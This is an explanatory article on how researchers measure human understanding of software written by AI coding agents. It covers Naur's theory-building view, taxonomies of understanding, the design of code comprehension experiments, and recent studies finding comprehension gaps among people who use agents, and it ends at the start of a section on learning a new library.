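# Measuring how well humans understand AI-built systems

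## What does it mean to understand a system that AI built?

Measuring how well people understand AI-built systems means finding out what they can correctly infer about software, trained models and research results whose design or code came largely from AI. Some methods test people directly, and others use evidence left by their work. Many of these methods come from software engineering, where researchers have run experiments on how people understand code since the 1970s. For most of that time, people wrote the programs and could answer their colleagues' questions about them. Software teams now also use coding agents, which are programs that write or change source code to carry out a task described in ordinary language. Monperrus notes in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) that teams use them to write tests, restructure programs and add features. As a result, a team can own code that none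 of its members wrote.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent for a module that retries failed card payments. The agent writes the module and a set of tests. The tests pass, and the developer skims the code, sees nothing odd and merges it into the shop's software. She could probably say what the module is for and which function starts it, and she might predict that a card declined on Monday gets a second try on Tuesday. But she may not know whether the module could charge a customer twice if the bank's answer arrives late, why it waits a day rather than an hour, or which file to open when the shop starts to accept direct debits.

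The passing tests are evidence about the module, so they do not answer any of these questions about her. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) makes the general point that successful verification does not by itself show that any human understands the result.

### Naur's theory of the program

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) gives an influential account of what she may lack. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge that programmers build up as they work, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle for what a person needs to do something well and also to explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. Someone who has Newton's mechanics in this sense knows that force equals mass times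 acceleration, but also sees how the law applies to pendulums and planets and can recognise the next case that resembles them.

A programmer who holds the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of it deals with and justify why the piece is the way it is. She can also respond sensibly to a requested change, because she sees how it resembles what the program already does. In the payment module, for example, she could judge whether direct debits, which can bounce days after they seemed to succeed, are enough like card payments to go through the same code.

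Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and received the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. Several of group B's major proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. Instead, they relied on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

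This is one of two anecdotes in the paper, and nobody ran a comparison. It is still useful because Group B could not reliably tell where a change belonged, even though it had the documents, the motivation and enough skill to finish a working compiler.

Naur also claimed, more strongly, that nobody could write such a theory down, because no set of criteria captures the resemblances its holder sees. He called re-establishing the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible". In his terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. By that standard, the payment module may already be dead when it is deployed.

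Coding agents have reopened the argument. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) says that if Naur is right, a model cannot learn a program's theory, so the programmer alone must still build and retain it. The paper itself holds that well-composed prose can convey the theory very effectively. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues, contrary to Naur, that the theory must be stored outside the agents, mainly in the code, because they retain nothing between sessions. There it can also be inspected and checked. In a demonstration by Monperrus, an existing agent built a new coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then correctly implemented the same specification from scratch.

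That result counts against the view that documents contain too little to rebuild a program from. It counts less against Naur than it seems to, because for him reviving a program means that a new team comes to hold its theory, and the bootstrap did not require anyone to do that. Naur even recommended discarding a dead program's text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which is close to Monperrus's proposal to treat the implementation as something that can be regenerated at any time. Researchers can measure human understanding without settling this dispute. Even if the code carries the whole theory, a developer still has to recover it from the code, and whether they can do so has to be tested.

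### Abilities that come apart

A theory in someone's head is hard to inspect. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to work with abilities instead, since people can show those. Their subject is AI models whose workings are opaque to the people around them, and their running example is a system that ranks job applicants. They sort the relevant abilities into six clusters:

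- **Recognizing** is grasping what a piece of information stands for, as when a hiring manager reads a number beside a name as a rank.
- **Assessing** is judging when an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate or unreasonable.
- **Predicting** is anticipating what the system will do with a given input.
- **Intervening** is acting on the system to reach a goal, either by changing what goes in (a better-aimed application) or by changing how the system processes it.
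- **Explaining** is giving the causes of an output, or describing how the parts work together.
- **Designing** is specifying which parts the system needs and how they must fit together to meet its requirements.

Speith and colleagues add that training a deep neural network is not the same as designing it, because the person who trains it does not specify how it works. The same reasoning applies to the developer at the online shop, who specified what the payment module should do and left the rest to the agent.

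For software it helps to redraw the list slightly.

| Ability | What it would take with the payment module | Nearest cluster in Speith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling what is there | Naming its main functions and settings | Recognizing |
| Predicting behaviour | Saying what happens when the bank answers late | Predicting |
| Locating a change | Pointing to the code that direct debits would affect | Part of intervening |
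| Explaining the design | Saying why it waits a day between attempts | Explaining |
| Modifying | Adding direct debits without breaking cards | Intervening |
| Reproducing | Writing an equivalent module without the agent | Designing |

Locating deserves its own row because it is easy to leave out. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, points out that an experiment which only asks people to change a given function doesn't test whether they can find the right place to make a change or tell what else it will affect. This is where group B went wrong. The match for explaining is also loose, because Speith and colleagues mostly mean explaining how a system works, whereas Naur's programmer can also explain why it is built that way.

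The developer can have one of these abilities and lack another. After watching payments go through for a few months, she may predict the module's ordinary behaviour well without knowing how it works. She may be able to repeat the agent's note on why the module waits a day but be unable to work out what it does on a bank holiday. If she has built payment software before, she could perhaps write a replacement without knowing how this module handles a late answer. The clusters form a rough pyramid, with designing at the top, but Speith and colleagues warn that a person can have a higher ability without a lower one. For example, someone may be able to explain how an output came about but not know enough about the field to judge whether it was appropriate.

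There is experimental evidence that people can predict an AI's answers without being able to explain them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more curves, a test known as forward simulation. Of the 51 people whose heatmaps were fully accurate, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 right. Only 12 of those 23 could then name the feature the AI used. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. A rule about the shape of a curve is hard to put into words, so some of the eleven may have known more than they wrote. Still, a researcher who had only asked for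 predictions would have credited all 23 with the same understanding.

So if we know only that somebody "understands" a system, we still don't know most of what she can do with it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for software that explains itself, adopts the abilities view and says a person understands something if she has "one or several" of the abilities. By that definition, the developer understood the module as soon as she recognised it as payment code. She did understand something, but it would not help her much when a customer complained about a double charge.

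### Levels and holders

Someone can have any of these abilities for a small part of the system or a large one. The developer might know what a single line does, how the module works, how it fits the architecture (the main components of the shop's software and the traffic between them), or what purpose it serves for the business. Knowing more lines does not necessarily mean knowing the architecture. Levy and Feitelson, in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects, managers and entrepreneurs and concluded that understanding a system is a distinct activity, largely detached from the code. It concerns the components, the flows between them and the considerations behind the design, some of which are not recorded in the code. An expert may be able to trace every path through one function of average complexity, but nobody can do that for a large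 system, so people treat most of it as a black box that they know how to use and look inside only the parts they need to.

The purpose of code can be hard to recover when an agent wrote it. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) distinguishes what code does, what it should do and what its author intended. Running the payment module shows much of what it does, and the developer's request partly specifies what it should do. But neither explains why the wait is one day. The developer never mentioned it, and the agent retains nothing from the session in which it chose the number. Unless someone recorded a reason at the time, a later reader can only make a plausible guess.

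A group can also hold understanding. Naur described a program's theory as something a team holds, and Zhu and colleagues define collective understanding as a capacity, without assuming a group mind. Members understand different things, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can keep doing all this as people join and leave. If the developer knows payments and a colleague knows the warehouse, together they may foresee that a late response from the bank could cause the same parcel to be sent twice, provided each knows to ask the other. A stored document helps only if people can find and use it. A team's understanding can also fall behind what its work requires, a gap called cognitive debt.

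### Readable code, and what a measure stands for

A neatly written module is not necessarily easy to understand. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) distinguishes four related concepts. Legibility is how easily the eye picks out the characters and layout. Readability is how easily one can read the code through, and familiar keywords and simple names improve it. Comprehensibility is how easily the code can be understood. Comprehension, unlike the other three, belongs to the person rather than the code. Studies of both code and ordinary text have found that readability and comprehensibility do not necessarily go together.

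Variable names can make code easy to read and still mislead the reader. Feitelson describes an experiment with six real functions. Some participants saw the original variable names, and others saw single letters instead. For three of the functions, participants were not significantly faster with the original names. Several participants made mistakes, all of them on versions with the original names.

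Nobody can observe comprehension directly, so every attempt to measure it relies on a proxy, something easier to record that stands in for it. A parent who wants to know whether a child ate lunch might use an empty lunchbox as a proxy. The proxy's validity is the degree to which it captures what the parent wants to know. An empty box is a good guide if the child brings her leftovers home, but a poor one if she gives her sandwiches away. Researchers ask whether a measure seems reasonable on its face (face validity) and whether it covers every side of what they mean to measure (content validity). Checking the lunchbox has good face validity, but it would have poor content validity if the parent cared about the child's whole diet.

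There are many proxies for understanding software, including records of who wrote the code and correct answers in comprehension tests. Speith and colleagues accept that, on a demanding philosophical view, even well-measured abilities are only fallible proxies for understanding. Someone can repeat an explanation without grasping it, or predict correctly by luck when a system has only a few possible outputs. To address this, they propose asking people to rephrase the explanation and to make predictions across a range of altered cases. Repeating without understanding is a greater concern for AI-built systems, since a developer who can consult the agent can pass on its answer without reading it. Feitelson warns that the test itself can allow shortcuts, because a programmer can fix some technical faults without knowing what the surrounding function is for.

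In their review of 95 code comprehension experiments published between 1979 and 2019, Wyrich and colleagues observe that studies often define comprehension only by how they measure it, for instance by the time people take to find a bug. This matters because two tests of "comprehension" may rank the same programmers differently. According to Wyrich, the few studies that have compared common measures overwhelmingly find that they do not correlate.

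### How much is enough

Wyrich defines comprehension as a person's deliberate act of inferring the meaning of code and the degree to which she succeeds. The degree is judged by comparing the person's mental picture of the code with the facts, in light of her goals. A complete picture is not always worth having. Someone hunting a single bug needs a different picture from someone who must learn the code in detail, and Feitelson even writes that "the task defines what 'comprehension' means." Zhu and colleagues say that how much understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, of what and for what purpose, but that what is true does not depend on anyone's preferences. If the module can charge twice, a developer who believes it can't is wrong, even if she needs to know little about it.

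Speith and colleagues therefore object to appeals to "sufficient understanding", which they find in Article 14 of the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, because such appeals ignore how requirements vary with the person and the purpose. At the shop, support staff who only use the payment module have to recognise its messages and predict what a customer will see next. The engineer called at night when payments fail has to find the fault and change the code without causing another. An auditor who certifies the module may never change its code. In Speith and colleagues' hiring example, an outside auditor has to assess whether the system's results so far meet a chosen standard of fairness and predict reliably that they will continue to meet it. A rejected applicant needs less understanding than this to assess a single decision.

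Redesign requires the most understanding. Whoever replaces the module has to know which of its features correspond to something in the world and which only reflect how the agent happened to write it. This knowledge is close to what Naur meant by a theory, and people would still need it even if automated checking improved. Zhu and colleagues cite a software practitioner, Litt, who argues that people who understand an evolving system get ideas for what to build next, even when they are no longer needed to check its current output.

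## How do experiments test whether someone understands a piece of code?

In a code comprehension experiment, researchers give people some code and a task that should be hard to do without understanding the code, then record how well or how quickly they do it. Most researchers want to learn something about the code, such as whether comments make it easier to follow, so they compare how people do with two or more versions, called conditions. The same tasks can also show whether a particular developer understands a particular program, but a task that separates easy code from hard code may not separate people who understand a program from people who don't.

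### A worked example

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, asked whether developers understand code faster when its variables and functions are named with words (`request`) rather than abbreviations (`rqs`) or single letters (`a`). They wrote 15-line C# functions and planted a fault in each. One function should have joined two lists of equal length by placing the second after the first. Instead, it put each item of the second list one position after the matching item of the first, where the next step usually overwrote it. Given the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, it would return 1, 2, 3, 6, 0, 0. The function runs without an error message, so to find the fault a reader has to work out what the code does and compare that with its purpose, which a comment at the top explained.

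Seventy-two professional developers took part online. Each looked for a fault in three functions, one in each naming style, and pressed the space bar on finding it. They then entered the line number, a description and a correction. The researchers timed only the search, so typing speed did not affect the measured times. Developers found an average of 0.78 faults a minute with words, 0.65 with abbreviations and 0.66 with letters, so they were about 19% faster with words. Abbreviations were not significantly better than letters.

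Words might just be easier to see, in which case the times would have little to do with understanding. To check this, the researchers also had every developer look for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, in three other functions. People can find these errors without knowing what the code does, and the naming style made no significant difference on this task. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports the same pattern among 88 Java developers. They found logic faults about 14% faster when names were longer and more descriptive, but the advantage disappeared when they looked for syntax errors.

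These controls are good evidence that the time people take to find a fault reflects comprehension, among other things. Hofmeister and colleagues concede that recognising what code does is easier than working out why it fails. They also told participants that each function contained a fault, which a developer skimming a payment module written by an AI agent would not know.

The researchers excluded 63 of the 135 people who finished the experiment, for reasons such as distraction or too little experience with C#. Fifteen of those excluded had failed to find a fault in three attempts. Leaving them out is reasonable when comparing naming styles, but a test of who understands the code would need to include them, because they may not understand it.

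### What 95 experiments asked people to do

Other researchers have chosen different tasks, measures, code and participants. Wyrich and colleagues counted these choices in the 95 experiments they reviewed. In 77, people had to provide information about the code. In 27, they gave an opinion, for example by rating how hard the code was to understand. Only 11 experiments involved debugging, and eight asked people to change code or fill gaps in it. Some studies used more than one kind of task. The table lists the main tasks, their counts, and a way to pass each with little understanding.

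| Task | Studies | What it captures | How someone could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the code | 33 | Whatever the questions cover | Looking up a name in the visible code, or guessing |
| Predicting the output for a given input | 26 | Ability to trace one path through the code | Following each line mechanically without seeing its purpose |
| Summarising the code | 22 | Grasp of its purpose | Rewording the function's name or a comment |
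| Recalling the code | 7 | How well the reader organised what she read | Learning the text by heart |
| Finding a bug | 7 | Ability to compare what code does with what it should do | Spotting an odd-looking line, or remembering the original |
| Extending or restructuring code | 5 | Ability to put understanding to use | Trying changes until the tests pass |

Wyrich and colleagues consider recall a poor test unless researchers design it very carefully. People can recite code without grasping its purpose, or forget the exact lines and still know what they do. They also object to testing comprehension by asking people to repair or extend code, because these tasks require problem solving too. A developer who fails to add direct debits to the payment module may understand the module but not know how direct debits should work. The objection is fair if the aim is to isolate comprehension. But whoever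 owns the module will eventually have to change it, so for her a modification task covers more of what matters, even though a failure is harder to interpret.

The experiments were mostly small, with between 5 and 277 participants and a median of 34. The participants were all students in just over half of the experiments and all professionals in only nine. The code was short enough to read in one sitting. One study used pieces of 3 to 24 lines, another aimed for 30 to 70, and a third considered 50 to 100 ideal. Researchers wrote their own code in 38 studies and used proprietary code in just three. So we learn most from these experiments about how people understand single functions, and very little about how they understand architecture, which the developers interviewed by Levy and Feitelson treated as something separate to understand.

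Researchers know about many of these weaknesses. In 79 of the papers, they listed a total of 376 threats to validity. About 41% concerned whether the results would hold for other people or other code, and 39% concerned whether something besides the condition being tested had caused the results. Only 15% concerned whether the measure captured comprehension. The most common specific threats were how participants were recruited (43 mentions), the measuring instruments (39), the content of the code (35), participants' programming experience (23) and the size of the code (22). Hardly any of the papers cited evidence that the threats they named affect results.

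Researchers had no accepted theory of comprehension to guide them, so in almost every study they devised their own tasks, mostly by intuition. As a result, studies define comprehension only by how they measure it. None of the 95 studies investigated what follows from understanding code, such as whether people who understand it better can estimate more accurately how long a change will take, so it is unclear how much a good score matters in practice.

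### Correctness, time and signals from the body

*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) extended the counts to March 2026. By then, 80 studies had measured correctness, 50 had measured time, 37 had collected people's own ratings, and 30 had recorded signals from the body or brain.

Correctness is the most direct of these measures, but it gives two developers who predict the right output the same mark even if one took ten seconds and the other five minutes. Time captures that difference, but a developer can be fast because they guessed or slow because they read carefully. Feitelson describes two ways to combine the measures. The cruder one sorts answers into three groups: wrong, right but slower than the median, and right and faster than the median. The other divides the correctness score by the time taken, but this gives a developer who gets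 eight answers right in four minutes the same score as one who gets four right in two minutes and misses the rest.

Signals from the body mostly indicate effort or attention. Researchers have recorded skin conductance, pupil size, and brain activity in a scanner. Eye trackers record which parts of the code people look at, for how long and in what order. Arvan and colleagues cite eye-tracking work in which novices tended to read code from top to bottom, while experts jumped to the parts that mattered. Hofmeister and colleagues used a cheaper substitute for an eye tracker, a screen that showed only seven lines at a time, which people moved with the arrow keys. Developers went back to the explanatory comments less when the names in the code were words, which may explain why they worked faster with those names.

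Physiological measures, such as where a reader looks, can help explain a result, but they can't show whether the reader reached the right conclusion. A developer may stare at the line that handles late bank responses and still misread it. More than a quarter of the studies published between 2010 and 2019 used physiological measures. Wyrich and colleagues regard these largely as feasibility studies, which still have to check the signals against ordinary test results.

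### Do the measures agree?

Wyrich reported that common measures of understanding mostly do not correlate with one another, so researchers need to know which ones to trust. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) reused data from ten experiments to evaluate a score computed from code. It analysed time, correctness, ratings and brain data separately, and left open whether all of them are good proxies for understanding.

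Arvan and colleagues compared 14 measures with the judgment of experts. They took eight Java functions of 18 to 22 lines from open-source projects and asked five experienced engineers to rank them by how hard they were to understand. The engineers first ranked the functions alone, then read each other's anonymous reasons and revised their rankings, and then discussed the remaining disputes in an anonymous forum. Some of them directly contradicted each other on 13 of the 28 possible pairs of functions at the start, and on four by the end.

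Separately, 44 computer science students read the same functions and answered questions about them. For one function, which checks whether a project name is valid, they had to say what it returns for the input "al_" and whether a certain constant appears in a condition. The first question requires them to trace the code, whereas they can answer the second by looking for a word. The researchers then ranked the functions by each measure and compared the result with the engineers' ranking, using Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is

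τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs,

so it is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

The time students took to predict an output had the highest value, at 0.86, which corresponds to about 26 of the 28 pairs being in the same order. The time they took to write a summary reached 0.71. Their ratings of how hard each function was to understand reached 0.50, as did plain reading time. Questions about syntax had the lowest values, at −0.21 for time and −0.37 for correctness. With only eight functions, five of the 14 measures were statistically significant, so the middle of this list is uncertain and the negative values may be noise. But the gap between output prediction and syntax questions is large, and it matters because syntax questions are common. Of 111 questions that Arvan and colleagues collected from earlier studies, about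 30 concerned visible features such as the number of loops.

They recommend measuring how long people take to predict a piece of code's output, because this is reliable and easy to collect. That advice holds for comparing pieces of code, which is what they tested. They averaged each measure over the students, and the correlations were lower and more variable for individuals. More importantly, prediction time can identify which functions are hard, but not which students understood them. Someone who takes four minutes on a difficult function may know it better than someone who gives up after one. To find out whether a particular developer understands the payment module, a researcher would still have to check whether her answers are right, preferably over many questions that require her to work out what the code does.

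### Experience, knowledge and order

A confounder is something other than the condition under study that also affects the result, such as programming experience. If the more experienced developers in a naming experiment got the functions that used words as names, words would seem to help understanding more than they do. When each condition has different participants, researchers can balance the groups by experience or skill, but only 6 of the 25 such experiments in Wyrich and colleagues' review did so.

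The more popular solution is a within-subject design, in which everyone works under every condition, so a slow reader is slow in all of them. But in Arvan and colleagues' study, students became faster during the session without losing accuracy, apparently because they got used to the tasks. If everyone saw the functions with words last, practice would look like an effect of the words. Hofmeister and colleagues therefore used every combination of six orders of naming styles, six orders of functions within a group, and two orders for the easier and harder groups. This makes 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 sequences, one for each developer. Of the 69 within-subject experiments in the review, 24 neither randomised nor balanced the order.

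In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared how well people understood code they had written themselves, code they had produced with a language model and code they had never seen. They used a crossover design, in which each participant goes through every condition but the order differs between participants. Each participant programmed one task alone and another with the model, and only read the description of a third. Later they searched for planted faults in all three pieces of code. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and the order of the tasks. They hid the study's real purpose from participants at first so that nobody would study the code unusually hard in preparation. They also planted four faults in some pieces and five in others so that participants couldn't rely on a fixed number.

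A crossover design cannot separate memory from authorship. Someone who wrote a line may notice that a plus has become a minus without working out what the line does. Oertel and colleagues asked participants about every fault they had marked and found that memory had played an important part. Some of this memory is part of understanding. A developer who remembers why she subtracted the fee knows something useful about the program, while remembering only the minus sign helps her much less when she has to change the code.

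Domain knowledge is another confounder. One of the functions in Arvan and colleagues' study computes an angle from two coordinates, which is easier to understand for a student who knows trigonometry. The researchers listed such background concepts for each function and, after the main tasks, asked students how familiar they were with them. Students who claimed some familiarity then answered a multiple-choice question to check it. Those with more background knowledge wrote better summaries, but background knowledge showed little systematic relationship with how long students took. A similar quiz would be useful for the payment module, because someone who has worked with payments for years could answer many questions about it from general knowledge, including some where this module differs from the norm.

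### Questions about a person's own code

The 95 experiments offer little guidance on how to test the developer at the online shop, who did not write the payment module but requested it, accepted it and is now responsible for it. Oertel and colleagues found that none of them measured people's comprehension of their own code. The review lists one field study, of a method for improving code, for which participants brought in code they had written. In nearly all the others, researchers supplied the code and could prepare questions in advance. They can't do this when every participant brings a different program.

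Computing teachers have long suspected that students hand in working programs they don't understand, which they may have copied or adjusted at random until the tests passed. To check for this, *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) proposes automatically generating questions about each student's program for that student to answer. One tool analyses the program's text for facts such as the names of variables and which functions call themselves. A second tool runs the program on test inputs and records what happens, including the values variables take. The system then searches a stock of question templates for those that fit the program, and fills in the blanks.

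Their example is a student's function that finds the smallest letter in a word. The function calls itself on everything after the first letter, stores the result in the variable `rest`, and compares it with the first letter. With an easy template, the student names the function's parameters. With a harder one, the student works out what value `rest` receives during the second call when the word is "ACDC". The student has to see that the second call deals with "CDC", so `rest` holds the smaller of D and C, which is C. Other templates test whether the student knows what a variable is for. They organise the questions with the Block Model, a scheme from education research that distinguishes knowledge of a program's text, its execution and its purpose, at scales from a single element to the whole program.

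*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) describes an early trial in which about a third of students had trouble answering questions, written by hand, about their own code. In one exercise, 71 students wrote a function that passed all its tests. Of these, 70 could name its parameters, but 19 could not say where the parameters' values came from when they tried the function out on a web page. Students who had taken programming courses before tended to do better.

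Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, then tried generated questions with 291 engineering students who had written a program to average rainfall figures. The questions were deliberately simple, yet 27% of the students missed at least one. Some students had to identify the line from which the program could jump to its error-handling code. Those who got this wrong earned a median of about 4,230 points in the course, against 5,370 for those who got it right. Mistakes in identifying variable names had no such relation to course points. As in Arvan and colleagues' study, the questions about visible features were the least informative. However, course points are only a rough measure of understanding because they also reflect persistence.

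Templates can only produce questions about things their writers anticipated, though *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025) has extended them to Scratch, a language in which children build programs from blocks. Language models are more flexible. *VibeJam* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 27 questions about websites that people had built with coding agents, and a manual check found them all factually accurate. People scored 0.76 on average, where guessing would give 0.50. They did better on questions about their site's features (0.875) than on questions about which functions its code contained (0.625). All of these questions test recall of what the site or its code contains, so even a perfect score would not show that someone could predict the site's behaviour or change it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) included questions on both recall and reasoning about code. It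 used a program to check that the right answers to the recall questions appeared in each person's code and that the wrong ones did not.

People taking such a test must not be able to give the questions to a model. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) had already put such questions to ChatGPT, and Arvan and colleagues banned AI tools and watched their students in person. A developer can also pick up answers while the agent works. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) asked people where they had changed an unfamiliar program, but their answers could not show whether they had found the place themselves or the coding assistant Copilot had shown it to them. The paper recommends testing people again after a delay and asking them to debug or extend the code they produced with the assistant.

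## How well do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

People usually understand a program less well when an AI just wrote it for them than when they just wrote it themselves. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by having people build or change something with AI help and then asking them questions about the result. The loss was large in one experiment with students and a few percentage points in another, and two small studies found no clear difference. The results also depended on how people used the AI.

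### Building a website with an agent

The widest gap comes from *(Im)Paired Programming*, a July 2026 study in which 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a small website. The site was a game called zic-zac-zoe, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. Students edited three files: HTML for the page's structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the rules of the game.

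Half of the students worked with Aider, an open-source coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Aider edited their files directly and showed them each change to accept or reject. The other half used a chatbot built on the same model. It could not see their code, answered only questions about syntax and gave at most a few lines of generic code, so these students had to write the program themselves. The study therefore compares two kinds of AI help. The researchers did not include a group without AI, partly because people in such groups often use it anyway. In one pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people told to work without AI used it.

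The students did not know they would be tested. After they submitted the game, a language model prepared twelve questions about each student's own code, three of each kind in the table. The students could not look at their files while answering, though some questions included a short excerpt. A score of 1 means every answer was right.

| What the student had to do | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
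| Tick the names that occur in her code, among invented ones | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Pick her own snippet from two that do the same thing | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Say what a snippet is for | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Say what would happen if a snippet changed | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Over all twelve questions, agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, conventionally considered a large effect. When they had to pick out their own snippets, they did little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But they were just as good at predicting the effect of a change. One such question was about renaming the line that shows whose turn it is, but only in the HTML. The JavaScript finds this line by its name, so the display would never update. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how their site behaves.

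The gap is widest on the questions that rely most on memory, and chatbot users had typed their own code, which may explain part of the difference. The gap on questions about the code's purpose is harder to explain that way, because students could read the snippet and only had to say what it was for.

Agent users also had more code to take in, with JavaScript files of 125 lines on average against 83, and their games met more of the requirements. Perhaps chatbot users simply got easier questions because their programs were unfinished. To check this, the researchers used regression, which estimates how a score varies with several factors at once. They started from the equation

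C = β₀ + β₁G + β₂B + β₃(G × B),

where C is the comprehension score, G records which tool the student used, and B is her score on a quiz about web programming that she took at the start. The last term allows prior skill to matter more with one tool than with the other. This equation accounted for about 40% of the variation in comprehension. Adding the accuracy of each student's game raised that only to 42%, and agent users still scored significantly lower. So once the researchers knew a student's tool and prior skill, the quality of her game added almost nothing to what they could predict about her understanding.

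In both groups, students with more prior skill showed better comprehension. Among chatbot users, they also made better games, but among agent users, novices submitted games as accurate as those of experts. A teacher or employer who looked only at the agent users' working programs could not tell the novices from the experts.

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: another way to win (occupying all four corners), colours for the two players' symbols and a reset button. This time, everyone had only the syntax chatbot. Students who had used the agent started from better games, but they met only an estimated 4 percentage points more of the new requirements, and the true difference could easily be zero.

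Delegating the first version neither helped nor hurt students on the extension task, and a second model suggests that this is because two effects cancelled out. In that model, starting from a more accurate game raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, and weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the comparison between the tools, because the researchers assigned the tools at random and could not assign comprehension. Students who understood more may also have been more careful or more interested.

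Agent users knew that there were gaps in their understanding. They rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups, students who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. They still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed its changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

### Comparing people with themselves

In a crossover experiment by Oertel and colleagues, 35 students, academics and professional developers each searched for planted faults in code they had written themselves, AI-generated code and code they had not seen before. The participants wrote short Java methods, such as one that calculates an invoice. For one of the methods, they could use a chat with Qwen3-32B, which the researchers ran on their own hardware.

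| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated seconds per fault | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Marks that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Found faults that people said they remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

All three differences in time per fault were statistically significant, though the one between self-written and generated code was barely so (p = 0.043, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Unseen code took more than twice as long as generated code. People who had asked a model for code, checked it and fitted it in therefore kept most of the advantage that an author has over someone who has never seen the code.

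People missed a fifth of the faults in code the model generated, but only about a ninth of those in their own. With the model, they took about 14 and a half minutes to program a task instead of nearly 25, then spent about 30 seconds longer looking for faults, so they saved about ten minutes overall. In a payment module, one missed fault could easily take longer than that to deal with.

Many of them did not notice the difference. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 18 rated their understanding of the two programs equally, 12 rated it higher for their own code, and 3 rated it higher for the generated code. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since people who rated their understanding of a program higher found its faults faster. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, including one who said they were done once the tests passed.

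Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (*More Code, Less Understanding?*) gave people longer tasks and let them consult their code during the test. The 69 participants were 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. In one pair of tasks, participants wrote a program that manages a gift list and added features to a Snake game. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote questions about the new code, and the researchers discarded about a tenth of these as trivial or meaningless. The questions covered things like which line did a certain job and why the participant had chosen an approach.

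The median participant answered 100% of the questions correctly after working alone and 87.5% after working with AI. After the researchers adjusted for the task, experience and other factors, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 11. But it also raised the median completeness of the work from 35 to 84 out of 100.

An open-book test probably understates the loss, because someone who doesn't know an answer can look for it. Participants switched between files more often after using AI, on average 87 times compared with 34 without it, and the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for program length. Many scores without AI were also 100%, which left little room to detect an advantage for working without it.

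The loss in understanding was greatest on the task where AI helped most. Master's students who wrote a set of tests from scratch answered 55% of the questions correctly on average if they had used AI and 93% if they had not. Only a dozen students did this task, so the exact figures are unreliable. For the 22 professionals and researchers, the estimated effect was about as large as for all participants, but so uncertain that AI could have made no difference or even improved their understanding. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether experience protects people from this loss.

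### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn how a tool works when AI helps them use it. A developer who never learned how a library behaves will find it hard to judge whether an agent has used it properly. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers with at least a year of Python experience who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the full solution. All the developers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

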